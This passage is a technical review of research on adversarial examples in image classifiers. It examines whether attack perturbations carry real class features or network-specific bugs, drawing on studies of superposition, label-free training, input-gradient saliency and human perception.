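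This answers Nakkiran's objection, because a perturbation without class features does not refute the claim that others have them. Nakkiran does not dispute that claim, and concludes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Engstrom and colleagues count the result as further evidence that transfer between models depends on shared features, because Nakkiran's perturbations no longer transferred and were no longer useful for training.

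If Nakkiran's perturbations contain no class features, a network that ignored all non-robust features might still be open to attack. How much this matters depends on how often ordinary attacks produce such perturbations without being designed to.

### Counting bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published in January 2026, estimates this from the reactions of other networks. It trains four more networks with the same design and training procedure as the attacked one but different starting weights, and averages their output probabilities. If $\tilde f$ is this average, the measure for an image $x$ and its adversarial version $x_{adv}$ is

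$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x), \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $JS$ is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the new one. A ratio near 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs as much as replacing the image with one of the new class would. A ratio near 0 means that their outputs hardly changed, and the paper calls such examples adversarial bugs.

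The researchers ran targeted PGD with 100 steps on a 50-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10. A dash means the paper lists no result for that perturbation size.

| Dataset and training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
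|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |
| SVHN, ordinary | – | 34.7 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | – |
| SVHN, adversarial | – | – | 14.2 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.3 |

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most successful adversarial examples at the smallest perturbation size are bugs, while almost none at 8/255 are bugs. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. At 3/255, it is 39.6% with a cut-off of 0.10 and 14.3% with a cut-off of 0.01.

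An attacker could still use the same bugs as the limit grows, even though the percentages fall, because any perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The percentages fall because PGD keeps lowering the loss after it has changed the network's answer, and with more room it also adds patterns that other networks recognise. The percentages also count only successful attacks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 94.1% of clean images correctly, 66.5% under attack at 1/255, and 3.7% at 3/255. By a rough calculation, the attack produced bugs for about 18% of all test images at 1/255 and about 36% at 3/255. Weak attacks yield a high *share* of bugs mainly because they seldom change features.

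The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. It would count a real feature that only some of them learn as a bug, and a quirk of their shared design as a feature. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale.

### What sets the bugs apart

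Two further tests suggest that the distinction is real. The first applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial examples with perturbations limited to 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples from Nakkiran's attack kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their true label 85.7% of the time.

This fragility offers another reason why new networks learn nothing from them. Training usually applies such random changes to every image, which would destroy much of the pattern before the network could learn it. A classifier trained without random changes might be able to learn the labels from these perturbations. But a pattern that a one-pixel shift can disrupt would be of little use for classifying natural photographs, so this would not show that the perturbations carry class features.

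The second test used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The loss around a bug had risen steeply in every direction plotted, unlike the loss around a natural image. With SAM, the share of bugs among successful adversarial examples fell from 64.3% to 27.8% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 and from 34.7% to 0.2% on SVHN at 3/255. But changing the features that CIFAR-10 networks share took a perturbation with an average length of 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Because SAM reduces bugs but barely affects how easily the shared features can be changed, the two weaknesses probably have different causes.

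### Features that share neurons

Another group of explanations looks for the cause inside the network. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. (A "feature" here is anything the network represents, whether or not it predicts a class.) Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength, the network reads

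$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ stands for the layer's values. The sum is the interference. It usually stays small because few features are active in any natural input, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with $j$ by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for $j$ by 0.5, although nothing about feature $j$ itself has changed.

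*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks become more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they pack in more features per dimension, but it is tentative about how much this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that this packing, called superposition, may be the main cause. In their small networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

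Their evidence from real networks is less direct, since nobody can yet adjust superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values as a combination of a few features, on an 18-layer residual network for ImageNet. The autoencoders worked better on robust versions of the network, as one would expect if those contain less superposition. In the last stage, PGD examples activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for FGSM examples. Since FGSM also fools many ImageNet networks, activating many extra features does not seem necessary for an attack.

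Gorton and Lewis do not deny that perturbations carry class information. They explain perturbation learning by saying that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". But interference alone does not explain why those combinations would be useful to a second network, which might arrange its features differently.

Stevinson and colleagues address this in their small linear network, where each input contains some evidence for every class and the correct label is the class with the most. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When a strong pattern of correlations linked the classes, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. With as many dimensions as classes, the classes did not need to overlap, and 1,000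 attacks produced no adversarial examples. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Their formula for the best perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$, $\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, has a consequence for the link between transfer and class features. The network's logits are $z_k = w_k \cdot W_e x$, so multiplying the perturbation by a natural input gives

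$$\delta \cdot x \propto z_k - z_j$$

This is the comparison the network uses to choose between the two classes, and these networks are more than 95% accurate. The perturbation is therefore a pattern that predicts classes in natural data, even when only 5% of attacks transfer. So a failure to transfer does not prove that a perturbation lacks class features, and some of the examples that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* counts as bugs may contain them. Nakkiran's perturbations are a stronger case of perturbations without class features, because new networks also failed to learn from them.

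*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connected superposition to non-robust features more directly. Elimadi trained small networks to reproduce 100 input features through 20 hidden units. Of these features, 30 were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were faint, with values up to 0.2. Elimadi called the faint ones non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinarily trained networks kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

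On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store. Elimadi assumes that non-robust features exist and explains what happens to them inside a network, so the study does not deny the feature claim. It does not test the claim either, because its inputs have no classes and so contain no features that predict a label. The attack was also very large relative to the faint features. At the highest sparsity, its length was close to 1, almost five times the maximum value of a faint feature. In real images, the gap between robust and non-robust features may be much less clear-cut.

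### Class regions that fill the input space

Geometric accounts start from the distance between an image and the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network's error rate on noisy images roughly predicts this distance. Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the versions of a CIFAR-10 image with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, while a typical noisy version is 5.54 away. Several real networks came close to this relationship between error rate and distance. It predicts the length of the smallest perturbation that causes an error but not its pattern, so it leaves open whether the perturbation carries class features.

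Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the samples spread across:

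$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal axis. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must pass close to every image, so a small step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250.

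The dimension may be less of an independent cause than this suggests. Random noise already spreads across nearly all 3,072 directions. If a small step from noise makes a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise, so their participation ratio is high. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave more structure in the samples, lowering their participation ratio. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects the distance from noise that it is meant to explain.

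Salvatore and colleagues call the experiments behind non-robust features empirically robust, but object that reliance on such features would not by itself explain why a robust network's whole region shrinks. Their own account does not settle whether a perturbation contains class features. If a region passes close to an image on many sides, an attack can enter it along a direction that predicts the class in natural data, as PGD often does, or along one that only a single network responds to, as Nakkiran's attack does. The size of the region explains why both kinds of perturbation are small, but not why a new network can learn natural classes only from the first kind.

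## Do the features in perturbations help models trained without labels?

A new network can learn to recognise natural classes from PGD perturbations, but in all the experiments so far it learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that this is too weak a test. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. A network can classify images by such a pattern even though it has nothing to do with the objects in them. Li and colleagues expect real features, such as those people use, to help with many kinds of learning, including learning without labels.

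### The test across training methods

They chose three methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two randomly altered copies of the same picture alike, and to represent other pictures differently. In masked-image modelling, a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures.

None of these methods produces a classifier, so Li and colleagues used a linear probe. They froze the trained network and used labels to fit a linear classifier to its internal values. The probe's accuracy on natural test images measures how much usable class information the network has learned to extract.

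Li and colleagues built "robust" and "non-robust" training sets from CIFAR-10 and from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They used the same search as Ilyas and colleagues, which alters an unrelated picture until a network represents it like a target picture, whose label it is then given. The search could change the starting picture by any amount for the robust set, but by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 for the non-robust set. The non-robust set was made using an ordinary supervised network. Li and colleagues then trained a network on each set with each method, and fitted its probe to the same set.

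Some methods do better than others even on natural images, so the researchers divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on natural images. The table shows these ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, with ordinary supervised training for comparison.

| Training images | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust set | 77.5% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
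| Non-robust set | 7.4% | 14.1% | 64.5% |

On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79.1% of its natural-image accuracy with the robust set and 43.3% with the non-robust set. Li and colleagues rate a feature by its worst result across the four methods, which on CIFAR-10 was 79.1% for robust features and 30.7% for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

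The CIFAR-10 scores are low but not negligible. In a related test, the contrastive network classified 78.5% of natural images correctly. If the same figure applies here, 43.3% of it is about 34%, more than three times the accuracy of guessing.

### What the test measures

The comparison with a backdoor fails on one point, because a planted pattern does not occur in clean test images and a network that relied on it would do no better than chance. Supervised networks trained on the non-robust set kept 64.5% of their natural-image accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, so the patterns they learned must occur in natural images and predict their classes. Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature requires only this. Li and colleagues add a requirement, and features that do not meet it can still satisfy the original definition.

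The new requirement is also very strict, because a feature fails it if a single method discards that feature. Contrastive learning often changes the colours of its training pictures at random, so the network learns to ignore colour. Such a network might confuse lemons with limes, but colour would still be a real difference between them.

A more serious problem is that the two training sets differ in more than the kind of feature. An image in the robust set can come to look like the object named by its label, while an image in the non-robust set still shows its unrelated starting picture, say a lorry, with a faint "frog" pattern on top. In supervised training, the label "frog" pushes the network to use the pattern. A contrastive network can tell the images apart by the lorries and other visible objects, so its training puts little pressure on it to represent the pattern. A diffusion model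 has to detect the pattern under added noise that is often much stronger. The poor scores therefore show that these methods miss a faint pattern when something more prominent is present, but not that the pattern is uninformative.

A fairer test would be to train the label-free network on natural images and fit only the probe to the non-robust set. If the network had learned the same features that appear in the perturbations, the probe could use them and would then do well on clean images.

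In a related test, Li and colleagues examined whether attacks transfer between networks trained on natural images. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between supervised networks and contrastive ones, which are trained without labels, even when both were 50-layer residual networks. This is better evidence for their view, because the contrastive network could have learned the patterns from ordinary photographs, yet it apparently responds to them only weakly.

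Another of their transfer tests is harder to interpret. Perturbations computed to raise the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 0.8%. But a perturbation can raise the contrastive loss by making a picture's representation less like that of its altered copy, without moving it towards another class. A simpler attack, which pushed the representation as far as possible from its original value, reduced accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

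### Non-robust features from label-free models

If the features from a supervised network suit supervised learning because of where they came from, features from a contrastive network should suit contrastive learning. Li and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They started from random noise and altered it slightly until a label-free network treated it like a particular CIFAR-10 picture. They then trained new networks on the results and tested them on natural images:

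| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with features from a model of its own kind. Li and colleagues read this as further evidence that non-robust features do not carry over between methods, and the supervised results support this reading. Supervised training reached only 18.7% with the contrastive features even though it had labels to help it find the pattern, so overlooked patterns cannot explain that result.

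However, the 60.0% score contradicts the stronger idea that non-robust features are useful only in supervised learning. Contrastive models also have non-robust features, and another contrastive model can learn enough from them for a probe to be right six times as often as guessing. When the search started from unrelated photographs instead of noise, the score fell to 41.8%. Visible objects competing with the pattern could explain the drop, although the two searches may also have differed in length.

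The details of training also affect what a contrastive network learns. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) perturbed the network's internal representations during contrastive training, which strengthened robust features and had no significant effect on non-robust ones.

### Do robust features give robustness?

Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on the robust set produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to withstand than PGD alone. A supervised network trained on a robust CIFAR-10 set had an accuracy of 15.2% under PGD and 3.4% under AutoAttack when perturbations were limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5. With another robust set and a limit of 4/255 on each value, the accuracies were 17.9% and 0.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that training on images made by PGD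 hides the gradients that PGD needs, so the network only seems robust.

The label-free methods did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the robust set with masked-image modelling or diffusion were slightly more robust than the others, but so were networks trained on natural images with the same methods. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data.

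Results in their own appendix suggest that the supervised figures depend heavily on how the network is trained. For perturbations of limited Euclidean length, accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.2% without random flips and crops and 19.5% with them. The second figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under their attack at a length of 0.5. So the original result may be less illusory than the 3.4% implies, at least when Euclidean length is limited. These results don't directly test the feature claim, which is about the patterns in perturbations, not whether a network can avoid learning them.

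### Published follow-ups

No one appears to have published a rebuttal of Li and colleagues. The replication in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* trained its networks with labels, so it does not address their claim. The closest follow-up, *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024), changed the task instead of the training method. Its classifiers had to tell drones from everything else, including things that were not in the training data.

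Lau and colleagues assigned random labels to the images, perturbed each image towards its label, and trained new classifiers on the results. Each classifier used one of three networks already trained on ImageNet. When the attack could change each pixel value by a quarter or half of its full range, two of the three classified new perturbed images almost perfectly, and the third did no better than chance. After training with the largest perturbations, all three were at chance on clean images. They conclude that non-robust features are not always useful.

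In two of the three cases, a classifier could identify the attack label from perturbed images, but what it learned did not help it classify natural ones, so the label claim held without the feature claim. However, the perturbation limit was half the pixel range, about 16 times the usual 8/255, and clean performance improved as the perturbations became smaller. Very large perturbations may make the training images too unlike clean ones. The classifiers also trained with labels, so the study does not settle whether label-free methods can use such features.

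### Small parts of meaningful features

Springer and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Li and colleagues. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose, from those that respond to unrelated quirks of a dataset. They describe the first kind as entangled with robust features.

This view predicts that attacks on robust networks should tend to transfer to other networks. An image of a dog contains many small cues, and two ordinary networks may learn different ones. A robust network has to rely on larger patterns that contain many of these cues, so an attack on it should change something that most other networks use.

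To test this, they built CIFAR-10 test images that matched the originals only in the features of one network, and gave them to a separately trained ordinary network. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from another ordinary network, and 83.7% when they came from a very slightly robust one, trained against perturbations of length 1/32. When the features came from a much more robust network, trained against perturbations of length 1, accuracy was only 56.3%. An ordinary network's representation is easy to change, so images built from it stay closer to their unrelated starting pictures. This could make the second network misclassify them, and may explain part of the gap between 58.3% and 83.7%.

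In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used 50-layer residual networks to compute targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They then counted how often other models assigned the altered photographs to the target class. One of those models was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with written descriptions instead of predicting ImageNet labels.

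| Network attacked | VGG16 | Xception | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 45.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Robust to length 0.1 | 78.8% | 77.2% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Robust to length 1 | 62.4% | 56.1% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The first row is consistent with Li and colleagues' account, since perturbations from an ordinary supervised network almost never made CLIP predict the target class. But they also did badly against the vision transformer, which was trained on class labels. Architecture can therefore block transfer even when the training method is similar. This matters for the test across methods, because only the contrastive and supervised networks shared an architecture. The masked-image model was a transformer, and the diffusion model had a third design.

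The other rows show that a slightly robust network's perturbations can contain patterns that affect a model with a different architecture and training objective. Those patterns are not necessarily robust, because an attack of 16/255 is far larger than anything these networks had learned to withstand. Transfer shows that many models respond to the patterns, but not that the patterns are noses or whiskers.

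Entanglement could also be compatible with the poor results for label-free training. In a natural photograph, the texture of a dog's nose appears with the rest of the dog, but in the non-robust set, a trace of that texture may lie on a picture of a lorry, where there is little for a method without labels to connect it with.

### When non-robust features mislead

A feature that predicts a class on average can still be wrong about a particular image. *Natural Jammers* looks for such cases without using any attack. It compares an ordinary 50-layer residual network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unmodified images of the ImageNet validation set:

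| Which network is right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Only the ordinary one | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the robust one | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

The study calls the 2,140 images that only the robust network gets right "jammed", and attributes the ordinary network's errors on them to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. If we attribute every disagreement between the two networks to non-robust features, these features help on 5,002 images and hurt on 2,140, so they point to the correct class in about 70% of the disagreements. With a more robust comparison network, the figure is 82%. These are rough estimates, because adversarial training also changes how a network uses robust features. They fit the original definition, but they show that the correlation with the class is far from perfect.

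To connect the errors with fine detail, the researchers blurred the images by removing high spatial frequencies. At one setting, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, but its accuracy on the images that both networks had got right fell from 100% to 85.1%. The blurring corrected about 680 jammed images and caused errors on about 4,900 of the others, so fine detail helps the ordinary network much more often than it hurts.

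Selection probably accounts for some of the recovery. The ordinary network gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so any change to its answers can only raise its accuracy on them. Its average confidence on these images was 52%, which suggests that many were close calls. Trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the jammed group and added 873. The researchers infer that jamming is a lasting property of the model and the data, and that small changes only affect which images are jammed. But two ordinary networks with different starting weights would also disagree on some borderline images, and the researchers do not report that comparison.

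When the researchers combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of a correctly classified one, the network gave the jammed image's wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The network repeated the wrong answer in 99.9% of cases when they recombined a jammed image's own fine and coarse parts. The misleading effect of the detail evidently depends on how it lines up with the rest of the picture, much as VGG19's response to a PGD perturbation depended on the image underneath.

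## Do input gradients and perturbations show features that matter to the task or to people?

Researchers who want to explain a classifier's decision often display the input gradient as a picture, called a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered. The usual kind of saliency map has a mathematical flaw that makes it an unreliable way to look for class features in the gradient. The gradients used in attacks do not have this flaw.

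### Changing the logit gradient without changing the classifier

Saliency maps commonly show the gradient of one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can change this gradient at will and leave the classifier as it was. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, because the common factor $e^{g}$ cancels:

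$$\frac{e^{z_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The loss gradient stays the same too, because its weights add up to zero:

$$\sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])(\nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x g) = \nabla_x L + \nabla_x g \sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]) = \nabla_x L$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $z_k(x)$ leaves the network's classifications unchanged but changes each logit's gradient from $\nabla_x z_k$ to $\nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x g$. Suppose that $g(x) = c\,(b \cdot x)$, where $b$ is a drawing of a bicycle and $c$ is a large number. The saliency map for every class then shows a bicycle, even though the network's training data may contain no bicycles.

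FGSM and PGD normally follow the loss gradient, so $g$ has no effect on them. The difference between two logit gradients is also unaffected, since $\nabla_x g$ cancels. However, an attack that tried to raise a single logit would fail, because adding the bicycle raises all the logits equally.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients also have a weakness, because adding a very fine ripple to the loss can change its slope a lot while barely changing its value. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000 x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope along the first pixel by up to 10. But an attack that followed such ripples would barely raise the loss, and since ordinary attacks raise it sharply, the gradients they follow must reflect more than ripples.

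### Why gradients have any structure

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often pick out the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If all the classes are equally common, one can treat $e^{z_k(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of the image $x$ within class $k$. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities, and

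$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid k) = \nabla_x z_k$$

On this reading, the logit gradient points in the direction that makes an image more typical of class $k$ under the implicit model. It will show real features of the class if the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. Ordinary training does not require this resemblance, because it constrains only the differences between logits.

They tested the idea with 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100. They trained one network with a penalty called score matching, which pulls the implicit model towards the real images, another with a penalty that does the opposite, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. Starting from random inputs, they followed each network's gradient towards a class and checked how often a separate classifier recognised that class in the result.

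| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Gradients from the score-matched network and the gradient-penalized network also looked cleaner. They were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels whose removal did not harm the ordinary network's accuracy.

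This supports the account, but the best generated images came from the gradient penalty, which does not explicitly model images. Making the network smoother may therefore matter as much as improving its implicit model. It is also unclear why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model, since the ordinary network in this experiment assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones.

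### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind saliency maps that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked the values in each image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient. They then made one copy of the dataset that kept only the fraction $k$ of values with the largest gradients and another that kept only the same fraction with the smallest, setting all other values to zero. They trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the second network's test accuracy from the first's. The difference should be positive if the assumption holds and about zero for a random ranking. Retraining is necessary because a network that has seen only whole images may fail on masked ones whichever pixels are missing.

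For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the values with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Three other network designs did little better, with differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points when 20% of the values were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the difference at 20% was about 15 points.

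The assumption held in at least one case, an ordinary fully connected network on the SVHN house numbers, although a robust network did much better. With 5% of the values kept, the robust network's ranking gave a difference of roughly 40 points.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, and the difference was again negative for ordinary networks when $k$ was below 30%. The failures therefore also occur with the gradients that attacks follow, so the freedom to add $g$ to the logits does not fully explain them.

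The test assumes that the retrained network uses the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, so they built images in which they knew exactly which pixels mattered.

### A digit and an empty patch

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of lines that is unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

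Both ordinary and robust networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the block without the digit to zero almost never changed their answers, so they relied on the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the top block.

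So an ordinary network's gradient highlights places where a digit appears in *some* images, whether or not the image being examined has one there. Shah and colleagues call this "feature leakage", but it is unrelated to the robust feature leakage that Goh measured.

They prove that this can happen in a simplified case. Each input has $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and everything else is faint noise. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the others. The gradient therefore identifies the blocks that can contain the signal, but not which of them contains it in a given input. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier, but ordinary networks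 with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way in an experiment.

### Effective without marking what is there

A small example shows why such a gradient still makes a strong attack. Suppose an input has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. A classifier whose score is the sum of the first five values is always right. For the input that starts $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, the score is 1 and its gradient is 1 in all five positions.

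An attack that lowers each of the five values by 0.3 changes the score to −0.5, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. Lowering only the value that contains the signal would leave the score at 0.7. Four fifths of the attack's effect comes from the positions that contain no signal in this input.

The perturbation still contains real class features, because in natural data a negative value in any of the five positions indicates class −1. The failure that Shah and colleagues found is therefore evidence against saliency maps but not against the feature claim. The gradient shows which changes would alter the model's answer, and those changes can involve features that the image doesn't contain. Perturbation learning depends on this, since it can involve adding a frog pattern to a picture of a lorry that doesn't contain one.

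The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. A more robust classifier could ignore any value between −0.5 and 0.5:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[\max(0, x_i - 0.5) - \max(0, -x_i - 0.5)\right]$$

The same input now has a score of 0.5, and the gradient is 1 in the first position and 0 in the rest. Even if an attack changes every value by 0.35, the score stays positive at 0.15. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to withstand changes of this size on such data, the gradients did single out the one position that contained the signal.

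### Averaging perturbations over many networks

People usually cannot recognise anything in a perturbation computed from a single ordinary network. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* argues that recognisable features are present but hidden, partly because gradients are noisy and partly because each network has learned only some of an object's features. If so, averaging perturbations over many networks should cancel the noise and combine the features that different networks have learned.

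The researchers took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten slightly noisy copies for each of 270 networks, computed an untargeted perturbation for every copy, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. The averages clearly showed the masking effect. For example, the average for a picture of a shark contained the shark's outline with its light and dark values reversed.

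Groups of twelve people then tried to name the class of the original photograph from the averaged perturbation. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Before showing people the perturbation, the researchers reversed its sign and rescaled it to match the brightness and contrast of ordinary images, according to *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, an earlier version of the study.

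They tested VGG-16, a network not used to make the averages. It recognised 38 to 56% of the averaged perturbations, depending on the attack, but only about 5% of those from a single network. They did not test people on single perturbations.

The outlines also appeared without the added noise, though less distinctly, so the noise did not create them. They appeared even with attacks that search by trial and error and use no gradients.

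Targeted attacks showed the generation effect, in which parts of a new class appear. In the averaged attack from "hen" to "cock", the bird's crest grew larger and redder. From "Siamese cat" to "tiger", the fur turned orange and the stripes became stronger. The researchers chose closely related classes because the features that different networks add for unrelated classes tend to cancel in the average.

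### What averaging can reveal

Averaging can make a very faint pattern dominant, though it does not create one. Suppose a common pattern accounts for 1% of the squared length of every perturbation, and the other 99% is unrelated from one network to the next. Averaging over 270 networks shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.37% of the original squared length but leaves the common pattern at 1%, so the common pattern makes up 73% of what is left.

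The recognition scores show that many networks' perturbations share the object's outline, but not that the outline is prominent in any one network's perturbation or that it fools that network.

The shared part can fool networks. The researchers kept only the sign of each value in the averaged perturbations and set every value's size to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding these perturbations lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from a single network, treated the same way, lowered it only to 63.3%. But this treatment enlarges the shared part to the full permitted size, so the drop is weak evidence of how much that part contributes to an ordinary attack.

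The perturbation's location also affected accuracy. When the researchers kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Keeping only the part outside the outline lowered accuracy less, to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although that part covered a slightly larger area.

The researchers suggest that human-identifiable features partly explain why perturbation learning works, but the evidence for this is thin. Their recognition test used untargeted attacks, which mostly reveal the class that the attack removes, whereas perturbation learning depends on the class that the attack adds. Also, when targets are random, most pairs of classes are unrelated, and averaging reveals least for unrelated pairs.

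### Can small perturbations sway people?

People might respond to a perturbation even if they can't see what it contains. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that when people saw an image only briefly, perturbations made them choose the wrong class more often. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbations before adding them, which preserved their strength and texture but broke their alignment with the image.

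Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, repeated the brief viewing with 38 people, using perturbations of up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. People made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often than with flipped perturbations. But perturbations this large might have hidden details that people needed. Without a time limit, people still made more errors in telling cats from dogs, 13.5% against 8.9%, which suggests that hidden details explain part of the effect.

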